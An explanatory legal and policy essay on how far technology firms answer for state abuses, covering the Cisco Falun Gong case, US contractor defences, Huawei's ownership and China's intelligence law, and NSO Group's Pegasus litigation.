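State tort law remains a possible route. The Falun Gong plaintiffs had also accused Cisco of assault, battery and false imprisonment, and the trial judge set those claims aside in 2014 after dismissing the federal ones. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (2026) describes the briefs that both sides filed on 2 September 2026. The plaintiffs argue that the Alien Tort Statute still gives federal courts jurisdiction over a foreigner's state-law tort claim if the tort also violated international law. Barrett herself had called the statute jurisdictional. Cisco replies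 that the plaintiffs raised this argument too late and that the Constitution does not let federal courts hear such claims.

The blog's author, who joined a brief for the plaintiffs, thinks they have a simpler argument that neither side raised. The Constitution lets federal courts hear disputes between Americans and foreigners, and Cisco is a Californian company. If that argument fails, the plaintiffs could sue in California's state courts, where a judge would have to decide whether Californian or Chinese law governs events that began more than twenty years ago.

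State law has become more useful to victims of military contractors. In 2009, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled in *Saleh v. Titan* that federal law barred state tort claims against contractors at Abu Ghraib. Within nine weeks in 2026, the Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *Hencely*, making such claims possible again, and ruled out the kind of claim that had led to the CACI verdict. The three Iraqis probably gain nothing from the change on state claims, because time limits would be a serious obstacle to a new suit more than two decades after the abuse. Future victims may do better if they sue early, and Scheffer also sees opportunities in foreign courts, where European liability law may help some of them.

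### Authority or independence

These rulings give companies conflicting incentives in how they describe their ties to a government. Morgan Lewis advises contractors to keep detailed records of government direction, approval and oversight, because they are the best evidence for a *Yearsley* defence. But a foreign ministry deciding whether to buy a company's software would read the same records as proof that the company takes orders from Washington. A company that proves the government directed a harmful act could also supply much of the evidence needed to attribute that act to the United States under international law.

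If the company instead says that it made its own decisions, it still appears independent, but after *Hencely* it has to defend its conduct much as any other private business would. For the worst abuses, claiming government authority may damage the company's reputation without protecting it. *Yearsley* covers only authority that the government could lawfully give, and torture is illegal whoever orders it, so CACI could not have protected itself by arguing that the government ordered the treatment of the detainees at Abu Ghraib.

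A contractor can sometimes gain a smaller advantage by making a less damaging admission. In *Chevron v. Plaquemines Parish*, also from 2026, the Supreme Court let Chevron move environmental claims from state to federal court because its oil production was connected to government contracts in the Second World War. The company did not have to show that the government had directed every act in dispute. A contractor can use this rule to reach what Morgan Lewis considers a more favourable court, but it still has to emphasise its connection to the government.

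A company can partly avoid this conflict because *Yearsley* applies to particular acts. It can claim government authority for a military project and independence for everything else it sells, though foreign buyers may not accept the distinction. Since the Cisco ruling, a company that faces only a federal human rights claim can also have it dismissed without saying whose orders it followed.

Cisco could not have used *Yearsley* in any case, because that defence applies to contractors acting under the American government's authority, and Cisco's alleged client was the Chinese government. A company working for a foreign government would have to claim that government's immunity, as the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group tried and failed to do.

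### An AI supplier with a defence contract

Suppose an American company supplies the Pentagon with a model that picks out military vehicles in drone footage, and the model mistakes a farmer's truck for a rocket launcher. If the company delivered the stock model it sells to other customers, *Boyle* would generally not protect the company. A contract that demands a certain accuracy but leaves the engineering to the company resembles the air conditioner order discussed in *Boyle*. The company would have its strongest defense if military officials had approved the feature that caused the error, such as a low threshold for flagging vehicles, after the company warned them that it would produce false alarms.

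Such cases may be uncommon. A buyer can specify a hatch completely, but a contract for a machine-learning system is more likely to specify results, while the company's engineers choose the training data that shape the system's mistakes. A model that met the approved specifications in January may also stop meeting them after an update in March, and the company would need a new approval to be sure of its defence.

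How the company delivers the model also affects which defense it can use. *Boyle* concerned the purchase of equipment, and the Pentagon told contractors in 2008 that the decision did not protect those providing services. A company that runs the model on its own servers for the military looks more like a service provider, so it would probably have to rely on *Yearsley* and show that officials directed what it did. If the contract required a human analyst to check every alert and the company skipped the check to save money, *Hencely* suggests that a state-law claim could go ahead.

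If the company followed its instructions and an officer ordered the strike, the company would argue that the military's decision caused the death. Alito's concern is strongest here, because a court could hardly decide how much the software was to blame without asking why the officer trusted it. The evidence might also be classified. CACI raised that objection too, and the Fourth Circuit rejected it in March, partly because a trial had already taken place without revealing any secrets, but a dispute over targeting software might never reach trial.

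Before the Cisco ruling, the Yale law professor Harold Koh warned that if the company won, American firms could conclude that they would face no liability for helping their own government commit abuses. Koh's examples, which Scheffer quotes, included building systems that "autonomously commit war crimes". State law still gives companies some reason for caution, especially when they depart from their orders or the orders were unlawful. But if the model did exactly what the Pentagon had lawfully directed, the farmer's family would have no one to sue in an American court, because *Yearsley* would protect the company and the government keeps its immunity for combat activities in wartime.

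## Huawei: why a company could not prove its independence

Huawei, the Chinese company that became the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, has spent more than a decade trying to show that its government does not give it orders, whereas an American contractor facing a lawsuit may want to show that its government did. In 2012 the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives investigated Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE. The committee was concerned that Chinese law appeared to oblige both companies to let the government use their systems for malicious purposes if it asked, though it did not conclude that either had breached American security. Huawei could not fully answer this concern with a clean record, because the committee was worried about what the company would do under a future order.

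### Who owns Huawei

Huawei's annual report for 2018 describes it as "a private company wholly owned by its employees". It had 96,768 employee shareholders, and its founder, Ren Zhengfei, held about 1.14 percent, according to The China Project's *Who owns Huawei?*

In *Who Owns Huawei?*, Balding and Clarke (2019) checked this account against media reports, corporate databases and court cases. A holding company owns all of the operating company. Ren owns about 1 percent of the holding company, and a "trade union committee" owns the rest. Balding and Clarke could not establish who sits on the committee or how they are chosen. Members of a Chinese trade union have no right to the assets it holds, so the employees' "shares" are at most contractual rights to part of the profits. According to *Is Huawei Really Employee Owned?* (2019) from NCEO, an American organisation that studies employee ownership,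 employees hold nearly all of the company's economic value but have no control over it.

Balding and Clarke's most contested claim was that Huawei "may be deemed effectively state-owned" if the union committee's stake is genuine and the committee works as Chinese unions generally do, because trade unions in China are public bodies. Li reported that Huawei called a press conference to rebut this. *Who Really Owns Huawei?*, a reply in the newsletter Pekingnology, objected that Balding and Clarke made a bold assumption after admitting that they lacked the information for a clear answer. Clarke later conceded that the suggestion was hypothetical because it assumed that the union independently exercises an owner's rights, an assumption that at least one later study disputes.

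The finding that employees do not control Huawei has held up better than the suggestion that the state does. That finding still damaged Huawei, which had cited employee ownership as evidence of its independence and could not show who controlled it instead. But ownership could not settle whether Huawei was independent. The company would be subject to Chinese law even if it were privately owned, and state ownership alone would not make its acts attributable to China.

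### Whether the intelligence law applies abroad

China's National Intelligence Law took effect in June 2017. Article 7 requires "all organizations and citizens" to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret any such work they know about. The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, discussed it alongside a counter-espionage provision. Under that provision, if state security officers ask a citizen or organisation for help that the law requires them to give, refusing counts as intent to obstruct the officers.

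The dispute is about Huawei's business outside China. According to the Financial Times, Huawei commissioned a 37-page opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and submitted it to the US telecoms regulator. According to Wikipedia's *National Intelligence Law*, Zhong Lun argued that the law does not cover Huawei's subsidiaries and employees abroad. Huawei then hired the London firm Clifford Chance to review the opinion, and Clifford Chance generally agreed with it.

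Donald Clarke, the law professor who co-wrote the ownership paper, read Clifford Chance's review and disagreed, concluding that China could still force Huawei to build a backdoor (a hidden way into its equipment). Wccftech's *US Legal Expert* reported both positions. Sinopsis' *Lawfare by proxy* questioned whether Zhong Lun's advice was independent, because the firm's managing partner is also its deputy Communist Party secretary. It also noted that the legal material Huawei cited carried a disclaimer that it "should not be construed as constituting a legal opinion" on Chinese law. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling (2019) found that the law does not define its geographical scope and, read literally, applies unusually broadly.

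The text therefore does not settle whether a Huawei subsidiary in Warsaw must obey. But Zhong Lun's argument, even if correct, addresses only part of the risk. Huawei does much of its engineering in China, and nobody disputes that the law applies to the people who work there. An officer who wanted access to a Polish network could approach the engineers in Shenzhen who write its software updates, without involving the Warsaw office.

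Zhang Yesui, a Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs, acknowledged that organisations must assist national intelligence work but said that "China asks companies to strictly abide by local laws" abroad. This is a policy that the government can change, and it gives Huawei no legal ground for refusing to help a security agency. Chinese law also increasingly applies outside China. China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network, calls this a long-term strategy that includes security laws and measures against foreign sanctions.

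The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion article, argues that the targets of Chinese espionage responded to Article 7 by scrutinising all Chinese citizens and companies. If so, Beijing lost some deniability by publishing a general duty to help its spies, because the duty made it harder for foreigners to see Chinese companies as independent.

### What Huawei offered its customers

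Huawei's chairman, Liang Hua, said in London in May 2019 that the company was willing to sign no-spying agreements with governments, including Britain's. Ren told foreign reporters that he would refuse a request to hand over customers' data. Huawei also opened a transparency centre in Brussels where customers and officials could examine its source code.

The most thorough inspections took place at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, near Oxford. It opened in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the British government, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*. Huawei owned the centre and employed its staff, who worked with GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. A separate oversight board reported on the centre's work to the government's national security adviser.

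In March 2019 the board published its most critical findings. Someone who exploited the defects in Huawei's products could stop a telecoms network from working, Fortune (2019) reported. But the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that protects British networks, did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) quoted that conclusion and pointed to a programme to improve the company's software engineering. Two years later the board acknowledged considerable progress in some areas but saw "no overall improvement" in software and security quality over three years, according to Total Telecom.

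Poor engineering is a good reason not to buy a product, whoever makes it. It gives criminals and every intelligence service, including those of China's rivals, a way into the network without the manufacturer's help. It is not evidence that Huawei would obey a secret order, though some reports of the British findings confused the two. But the defects made it harder for Huawei to clear itself. A deliberate backdoor can look like an ordinary programming mistake, so an inspector who finds hundreds of mistakes cannot easily rule out that one was deliberate.

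Even perfect code would have proved little about Huawei's independence. The inspectors could examine software Huawei had already written, and they had to be sure that the same software was running in the network, but they could not examine future updates. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) also records that the board had no input into the government's decisions about Huawei that year.

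### Why a denial changes nothing

These assurances had so little effect because a vendor would give them whether or not they were true. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a vendor would obey a secret order from its home state. An obedient vendor will deny this because admitting it would end its sales, and an independent vendor will deny it because the denial is true. The denial therefore gives the regulator no reason to change the 30 percent estimate, however often the vendor repeats it.

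Now suppose that the home state issues an order and the vendor publicly refuses. The regulator thinks that 80 percent of independent vendors would do this, but only 10 percent of obedient ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the vendor is obedient becomes

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.03 / 0.59,

or about 5 percent. The refusal is convincing because it is costly. A vendor that defies its own government risks prosecution and lost contracts, and one that meant to obey would rarely pay that price. If the home state could cheaply stage refusals, so that 60 percent of obedient vendors would also produce one, the same refusal would lower the figure only to about 24 percent.

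Apple gave evidence of this kind in 2016, when it went to open court to fight an FBI demand that it help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Huawei would find it much harder to do the same. Article 7 requires it to keep intelligence work secret, so announcing a refusal could break the law. Huawei may also never have received an order that it could refuse. Ren has promised to refuse such an order, but a company that would obey could make the same promise just as easily.

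It would be unfair to count the lack of a refusal heavily against the company. If the regulator knew that the vendor had received an order and stayed quiet, the figure would rise from 30 to about 66 percent. But if there is only a one in ten chance that the vendor ever received an order, its silence raises the figure to 32 percent. The figure therefore still depends mostly on the home state's laws and politics, which Huawei cannot change.

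The same reasoning applies to the other assurances. An independent vendor and an obedient one would both sign a no-spying agreement, so a signature doesn't distinguish them. An inspection helps only if an obedient vendor is more likely to fail it, and one that has not yet received an order has nothing for inspectors to find. A regulator must also weigh the estimated risk against the possible harm. A 5 percent risk may be too high for the core of a national network, where a hostile supplier could cut off millions of people, while 30 percent may be acceptable for a single rural mast.

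### From export controls to removal orders

In 2018 the US Congress barred federal agencies from buying Huawei equipment, and Australia kept the company out of its 5G networks. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, so American suppliers needed an export licence to sell to it. A year later the department extended the controls to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American technology.

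The chip controls also changed British policy. In January 2020 Britain decided to let Huawei supply a limited share of its 5G equipment. In July it reversed the decision and ordered operators to remove the equipment by the end of 2027, because British officials expected the American rules to force Huawei to use components they could not vouch for. The inspectors in Banbury had not found a backdoor, but the American sanctions had made the equipment riskier, whether or not Huawei was independent of Beijing.

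The European Union's 5G Security Toolbox of 2020 recommended that governments assess suppliers and restrict high-risk ones in sensitive parts of their networks, but each government decided how far to go. Charalambous and Michael (2026), in *The spotlight on suppliers*, describe the European Commission's January 2026 proposal to revise the EU's Cybersecurity Act as the natural next step. Under the proposal, the Commission could designate a foreign country as a source of cyber risk. Suppliers with ties to that country could then count as high-risk, and the EU could exclude them from essential infrastructure. Mobile operators would have up to 36 months to remove such suppliers' components from key parts of their networks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

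Operators objected to the cost. GSMA Intelligence, the research arm of the mobile industry's trade body, estimated that removing Chinese equipment would cost up to $46 billion, about three times the Commission's figure (Huang, 2026, *EU push to remove Huawei, ZTE gear*). The operators have an interest in a high estimate. EU governments also asked for a more flexible deadline that would depend on risk and the available alternatives (Telecompaper, *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*).

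At the end of November 2026, the governments reportedly dropped the power to designate countries because they feared Chinese economic retaliation. Relaying a Politico report, Kitson (2026) writes in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* that regulators could still ban or remove equipment from individual companies. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that refusing to name high-risk adversaries could weaken Europe's influence. The legislation was still a draft in early December, and Huawei remained a likely target.

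Assessing each company individually may be less fair than it sounds. If the main evidence against Huawei is the Chinese law that applies to every Chinese company, an assessment of Huawei may simply repeat an assessment of China without naming the country.

An Estonian case tests how much evidence a government needs. In 2022 the telecoms operator Elisa Eesti asked for permission to use Huawei equipment, and the authorities allowed it only for a limited transitional period. They based the decision mainly on the fact that Huawei had made the equipment, rather than on the technical features of each component, according to Just Security's *Cybersecurity Meets Geopolitics at Top EU Court*. Elisa challenged the decision, and the case reached the EU's highest court.

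In March 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta proposed that the Court of Justice of the European Union allow governments to exclude equipment because its manufacturer is a security risk, but not on "general suspicion". Under her proposal, governments must assess how the operator would use the equipment and what risks that use creates, and judges must be able to check whether the ban is proportionate. The court's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026) notes that her opinion does not bind the judges.

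Under this standard, a company like Huawei could win by showing that its equipment sits where an attack would do little harm, without having to prove its independence. Engineers can check this because it is a claim about the network. The government does not have to prove that Huawei would spy.

### The allegations in Uganda and Zambia

In August 2019 The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had personally helped two African governments spy on political opponents. The article, which Kaieteur News (2019) reprinted, relied on senior security officials who had worked with the technicians. It said the technicians had intercepted encrypted messages and social media and used mobile phone data to track people's movements.

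In Uganda the target was Bobi Wine, a popular musician and member of parliament. The authorities allegedly used spyware to help disrupt his concerts. In Zambia the targets were opposition bloggers running a news site critical of President Edgar Lungu. Huawei denied the allegations. Zambia's government spokeswoman, Dora Siliya, called the report "malicious", according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei denies helping governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents*. SecurityWeek reported that Uganda also denied the allegations.

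The Wall Street Journal found no evidence that Huawei's executives in China knew of or approved the technicians' work (Tredger, 2019, *Huawei rejects spying allegations in Africa*). No court is publicly known to have held the technicians, Huawei or the officials liable.

If the allegations are true, the technicians helped Uganda's security services spy on the country's own citizens, which is a different harm from the one that worried London and Washington. Nothing in the report suggested that Beijing had asked the technicians to help, so under the rules on attribution the spying would probably count as Uganda's conduct and not China's. Huawei could have done everything the officials described even if it was completely independent of the Chinese state.

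### What exclusion achieves, and for whom

A ban on a supplier protects the country that imposes it from future harm, but it does not establish what happened or compensate anyone the supplier's products have already harmed. Bobi Wine, for example, gained nothing when Britain told its operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment.

At least one court has awarded compensation to a buyer of Huawei equipment that was ordered to remove it. In 2023 Denmark's Centre for Cybersecurity ordered TDC NET, the country's largest digital infrastructure operator, to remove Huawei equipment from part of its fibre network. In June 2026 a Copenhagen court found that the order amounted to expropriation, because TDC NET had built the network in good faith since 2011 and the state had singled the company out. The court awarded it 80 million kroner (about $12 million) of the 195 million it had sought (Xu, 2026, *Danish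 court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*). Under EU law, however, Ćapeta considers such a ban a limit on how a company may use its property, which normally earns no compensation unless the burden is disproportionately heavy.

Bans based on a home state's laws also give a company little reason to resist that state's orders, because it loses the market however it behaves. They instead put pressure on the home state, which could restore its exporters' reputation by giving companies the right to challenge intelligence orders in an independent court. China has not done so, even though Huawei has lost much of its business in the West.

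China also argues that the bans are protectionist. A spokesperson for its trade promotion agency said in July 2026 that the EU's draft went further than security required and conflicted with World Trade Organization rules, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Chinese businesses warn EU's proposed cybersecurity and industrial bills violate WTO rules* (2026). The objection has some force, since Huawei's main European competitors, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, stand to gain its customers. Donald Trump also suggested in May 2019 that Huawei might form part of a trade deal with China, which is hard to reconcile with American officials' claims about how grave the danger was.

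But protectionism does not explain everything. Australia and Britain excluded Huawei although neither had a major manufacturer of mobile network equipment to protect. European operators, which would pay for the replacement, publicly opposed the EU plan, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). EU governments became more lenient and gave up the power to name countries, reportedly because they feared for their trade with China. A government can have both a real security reason and a commercial one for the same ban, and the two are hardest to separate when it publishes no assessment of the particular equipment.

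## Spyware: private sales under state licence

Israeli spyware makers need a licence from the defence ministry to sell surveillance software abroad. This makes Israel's hold over them easier to establish than Beijing's over Huawei, where European regulators had to guess what the Chinese government might one day ask of the company. The most prominent Israeli spyware maker is NSO Group, a private company that veterans of an Israeli military cyber unit founded around 2010. Its main product, Pegasus, lets a police force or intelligence agency read a phone's messages, take screenshots and copy its contacts without the owner noticing.

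NSO is one of many spyware sellers. Berger (2026), in *Litigating Commercial Spyware*, cites a count of 74 governments that had bought commercial spyware or phone-forensics tools, 56 of them from Israeli companies. At least 14 of the European Union's 27 members have bought spyware. Berger also warns that NSO attracts far more press coverage and litigation than its rivals, so suing a less famous company would probably be harder.

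### How a sale of Pegasus works

Once NSO has a government buyer, it applies for an export licence under a 2007 Israeli law. Ministry officials review the buyer and the declared purpose, normally fighting terrorism and serious crime. NSO then sets up the system, trains the agency's staff and supplies updates. The agency enters the number of a phone it wants to watch, and Pegasus breaks in through a software flaw, often one unknown to the software's maker. The most valuable attacks work without the owner clicking on anything. Targets usually learn of the intrusion only if a company such as Apple or WhatsApp warns them or a laboratory such as the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab examines the phone.

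| Party | What it knows | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| NSO | The customer and the contract; how much it sees of targets and their data is in dispute | The methods of attack, the updates and technical support |
| Israeli defence ministry | The buyer and the declared purpose | Whether the sale goes ahead and whether the licence continues |
| Foreign agency | The targets and the data it collects | Whom to spy on and what to do with the results |
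| Target | Usually nothing | Almost nothing |

NSO has long said that it cannot see what its customers collect, but evidence from Poland casts doubt on this. Poland bought Pegasus in 2017, when the Law and Justice party led the government. Prosecutors say the authorities used it against 578 people, including opposition politicians. According to Notes From Poland's *Israeli producer had access to data harvested by Poland using Pegasus spyware* (2026), the party insists that it used Pegasus only with court approval, against people legitimately suspected of wrongdoing.

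*Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* (Smalley, 2026) describes an analysis by Poland's Internal Security Agency that prosecutors released in October 2026. According to the analysis, the anti-corruption bureau that ran Pegasus did not fully control it. The server module that infected phones stayed under the "exclusive control" of the manufacturer, NSO, and the bureau lacked passwords to many administrator accounts. NSO could change the software remotely while surveillance continued. The surveillance data passed through servers outside Poland, which gave NSO "technical access" to it, but the prosecutors could not say whether the company had looked at any of it.

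Prime Minister Donald Tusk has gone further than the prosecutors. On 2 December he said that NSO had "full access" to the data (Smalley 2026, *NSO Group had ‘full access’ to data collected through spyware*). He has also said it is "beyond any doubt" that the company cooperates with Israeli intelligence. Tusk is not a neutral witness, because his political rivals bought the system and the surveillance reached his wife, his daughter and his lawyer. The findings about servers and passwords show that a government using foreign spyware may expose its own secrets, including the names of the people it is watching, to a company in another country, but they do not show that Israeli intelligence received anything.

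### Licences as diplomacy

In January 2022 The New York Times reported that Israel had used Pegasus licences to gain diplomatic support. Mexico and Panama began voting more favourably to Israel at the United Nations after they obtained the program, though the timing does not prove that the licences changed their votes. Sales also helped to build ties with Arab governments before the Abraham Accords of 2020, in which the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain recognised Israel. Israel withheld Pegasus from some countries, including Ukraine, when a sale might have damaged its relations with Russia.

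The reporting on Saudi Arabia is stronger evidence of state involvement. NSO suspended its Saudi contract after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, and Israeli officials reportedly pressed the company to resume it. The New York Times reported that Israel's defence ministry let the Saudi licence lapse in 2020, then told NSO to restore the service after Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman telephoned Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Netanyahu's office denied that he had offered spyware to foreign leaders in return for political favours.

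If the account is accurate, Israel did more than permit a private sale. A licence leaves the company free to refuse a customer, but here officials pressed NSO to take back one it had dropped. That alone would not make Israel responsible for what Saudi agents did with Pegasus. Its responsibility would depend on the rules on control and complicity.

After the United States put NSO on a trade blacklist in November 2021, Yair Lapid, then Israel's foreign minister, said, "NSO is a private company, it is not a governmental project." He added that the listing had nothing to do with Israeli government policy. His description of NSO is accurate about its ownership, but it leaves out the defence ministry's power over every export.

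### WhatsApp v. NSO Group

In May 2019, attackers used a flaw in WhatsApp's voice calls to send Pegasus to about 1,400 phones. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2026) puts the targets in 20 countries. *WhatsApp sues Israeli firm NSO over cyberespionage* (Space War, 2019) reports that WhatsApp identified more than 100 human rights defenders and journalists among them. In October 2019, WhatsApp and its owner, now called Meta, sued NSO, relying mainly on American and Californian laws against computer hacking and on WhatsApp's terms of service.

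NSO first argued that no American court could hear the case. It said it had acted as an agent of its government customers and so shared the immunity that protects foreign officials acting in their official capacity. In July 2020 Judge Phyllis Hamilton rejected this argument because NSO had not shown that a judgment against it would amount to enforcing a rule against a foreign state.

On 8 November 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the same result with a shorter argument. Judge Danielle Forrest's opinion in *WhatsApp v. NSO Group Technologies* (Forrest 2021) rests on the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, which defines a "foreign state" broadly enough to include a company that is a state organ or that a state mostly owns. She reasoned that Congress meant the law to cover every kind of entity, so a company outside that definition cannot claim the older, judge-made immunity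 for officials. NSO was privately owned and had no claim to immunity. The Supreme Court declined to hear its appeal in January 2023, more than three years after WhatsApp sued.

Private ownership allowed Lapid to say that NSO was not a government project, but it also meant that the company could not invoke the immunity law. A majority state-owned company could invoke it, though it would often lose because the law makes an exception for commercial activity.

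In December 2024 Hamilton found NSO liable without a trial. She found that NSO's installation server had sent messages through WhatsApp's Californian servers 43 times in May 2019 (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*). In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages.

On 17 October 2025 Hamilton cut the punitive award to nine times the compensation, or about $4 million, which brought the total to $4,447,190. According to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*, a higher ratio requires "particularly egregious" conduct, and she thought courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful smartphone surveillance to judge whether NSO's conduct met that standard. This reasoning favours early offenders in any new technology, because courts have few earlier cases to compare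 with theirs.

In the same ruling Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, directly or through an intermediary or proxy, but the order does not bind NSO's customers or protect Meta's other products. NSO had warned that such an order could "force NSO Group out of business". Hamilton refused in December to suspend it during NSO's appeal, which challenges the findings on liability, the injunction and the damages. Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) shows the two sides and outside groups still filing briefs after May 2026, and no ruling on the appeal had been reported by early December.

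The ban has already proved hard to enforce. In June 2026 Meta asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over new attempts to trick WhatsApp users into clicking malicious links. One of Meta's investigators attributed 23 new accounts to NSO based on "technical and behavioral signatures" but did not disclose the details. On 16 October Hamilton refused the request. She found that WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence and had not met the required standard of proof, but she did not find that NSO had obeyed the order.

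Apple dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information, according to *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026). Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, told Smalley that requiring such disclosures would bring "complete impunity for the spyware industry". A judge can keep evidence from the public, but the defendant's lawyers would normally still see it.

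### Who chooses the target

Spyware companies argue that the customer alone chooses the target. NSO says it licenses Pegasus and gives "advice and technical support", while a government with legal surveillance powers decides whom to watch. This is a reasonable description of many sales of dangerous equipment. A rifle maker does not pick a soldier's targets. Police also need ways to read the phones of kidnappers and terrorists, and a supplier that watched every operation would create a security risk for honest customers, as the Polish findings suggest.

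Hamilton was already unconvinced in 2020 that NSO had merely followed its customers' directions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group lawsuit re hacking WhatsApp users*. Court filings that became public in November 2024 further supported her doubts. In them, WhatsApp quoted testimony that a customer only had to enter a phone number and press a button, and NSO's system did the rest. The agency chose the victim, but NSO had designed the hack and ran much of the system that carried it out.

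NSO was liable for its own conduct towards WhatsApp. It had used WhatsApp's servers without permission and broken the terms of service, which would have been unlawful whoever chose the phone numbers. A seller can use the customer's choice of targets to distance itself from the surveillance, but not from the hacking that made it possible.

The court punished only the wrong done to WhatsApp, and the compensation covered the company's costs in responding to the attack. The damages of $4.4 million come to about $3,200 for each phone, but none of the money was for the phones' owners. No American jury has yet decided whether a spyware company owes anything to a journalist whom its customer chose to watch.

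### The seized documents

In July 2024 The Guardian and the journalism network Forbidden Stories reported that Israel had seized documents from NSO to keep them out of the WhatsApp case. They relied on files that hackers had taken from Israel's justice ministry. According to the files, officials obtained a secret order from an Israeli court in July 2020, days after Hamilton had let the case proceed, and removed material from NSO's offices. A gag order kept Israeli media from reporting it. The ministry denied trying to obstruct the American litigation.

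The seizure is well documented in the leak, but no American court has made a finding about it, and the motive is partly an inference from the timing. A government may also have ordinary security reasons for keeping details of hacking tools from a foreign court. Hamilton did find that NSO had failed to hand over the Pegasus source code in a usable form, and she penalised the company for it. NSO had offered to show the code only in Israel and only to an Israeli citizen.

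If the leaked account is right, Israel intervened to protect the secrets of a firm that it later said was not a government project. Israel could influence the evidence without becoming a party to the case or defending its licences in court.

### Suits by people who were spied on

WhatsApp won because it had servers in California, the money for six years of litigation and engineers who could trace the attack. People whose phones Pegasus infected have had much less success. The Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* reports at least 226 infections among employees of El Faro, a Salvadoran news organisation, between June 2020 and November 2021. The attacks intensified around its major stories. El Faro's co-founder Carlos Dada and his colleagues sued NSO in California in November 2022, asking the court to make the company delete their data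 and name the client who had ordered the spying.

A judge dismissed the case in March 2024 as "entirely foreign". The Ninth Circuit revived it in July 2025, but on 30 September 2026 the trial court dismissed it again, this time because it lacked jurisdiction over NSO. The journalists had argued that the attacks used compromised infrastructure in California (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). They plan to appeal. NSO has not had to name its customer in the nearly four years since they sued.

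Khashoggi's widow, Hanan Elatr Khashoggi, lost her case against NSO in Virginia for a similar reason. In May 2025 a federal appeals court accepted that someone might have intercepted her data there, but held that NSO had not directed its conduct at Virginia, according to MLex's *NSO gets dismissal of journalist's widow's Pegasus spyware case affirmed* (2025).

A federal court in Oregon was more willing to find jurisdiction in a case against DarkMatter, an Emirati company, and three former American intelligence operatives. Loujain AlHathloul, a Saudi women's rights activist, accused them of hacking her phone. In its *Opinion and Order on Defendants’ Motions to Dismiss* (2025), the court found jurisdiction because she had alleged an intentional wrong against her while she was in the United States and the defendants had other American connections. Few people spied on by a foreign agency could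 bring such a case, because most never leave the agency's reach.

American judges have tended to point these plaintiffs towards Israeli courts. Berger interviewed lawyers involved in cases there and concluded that the proceedings are secretive and have so far produced no meaningful redress. Suing the government that bought the spyware can work better if the harm happened in a country with independent courts. In January 2026 a London court ordered Saudi Arabia to pay more than £3 million to Ghanem al-Masarir, a dissident living in Britain, over Pegasus spying. An El Faro reporter in San Salvador would have to seek the same remedy in El Salvador, possibly from the government that ordered the surveillance.

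### An American owner under an Israeli licence

In October 2025 American investors bought control of NSO. The Israeli news site Calcalist reported that the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds led the group, and David Friedman, a former American ambassador to Israel, became executive chairman soon afterwards. NSO said that its headquarters and core operations would stay in Israel, under the defence ministry's supervision.

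The sale therefore led to no publicly known change in licensing. NSO still needs Israel's permission to export, and it remained on the American blacklist in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026). The blacklist restricts what American suppliers may sell to NSO, but it does not forbid Americans from owning the company.

The company's owners are now within reach of American law, but Israel decides where it can sell. The new owners do little to reassure buyers worried about Israeli influence, and they give buyers worried about American influence a new reason to hesitate. Someone harmed by Pegasus may benefit if the owners hold assets and make decisions in the United States, but would still need evidence of what the owners themselves had done.

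### Greece, Italy and China

In another spyware scandal, in Greece, the state licensed exports but denied being a customer. Intellexa, a group of companies founded by the former Israeli intelligence officer Tal Dilian, sold a program called Predator partly through Athens. Greek investigators identified 87 people who had been targeted with it, including ministers, journalists and the opposition politician Nikos Androulakis. The national intelligence service had also been wiretapping some of them by conventional means. The head of the service and the prime minister's chief of staff resigned in August 2022. The government has always denied buying or using Predator, but it admitted licensing Intellexa to export the program to Madagascar.

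A senior Greek prosecutor cleared the intelligence service and other state bodies in 2024, and only four private individuals went on trial. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted all four, including Dilian, of offences over illegal access to private communications and data, but suspended their prison sentences pending appeal. The people behind the product were convicted while no court has established who chose the targets, which is the opposite of what the sellers' argument would predict.

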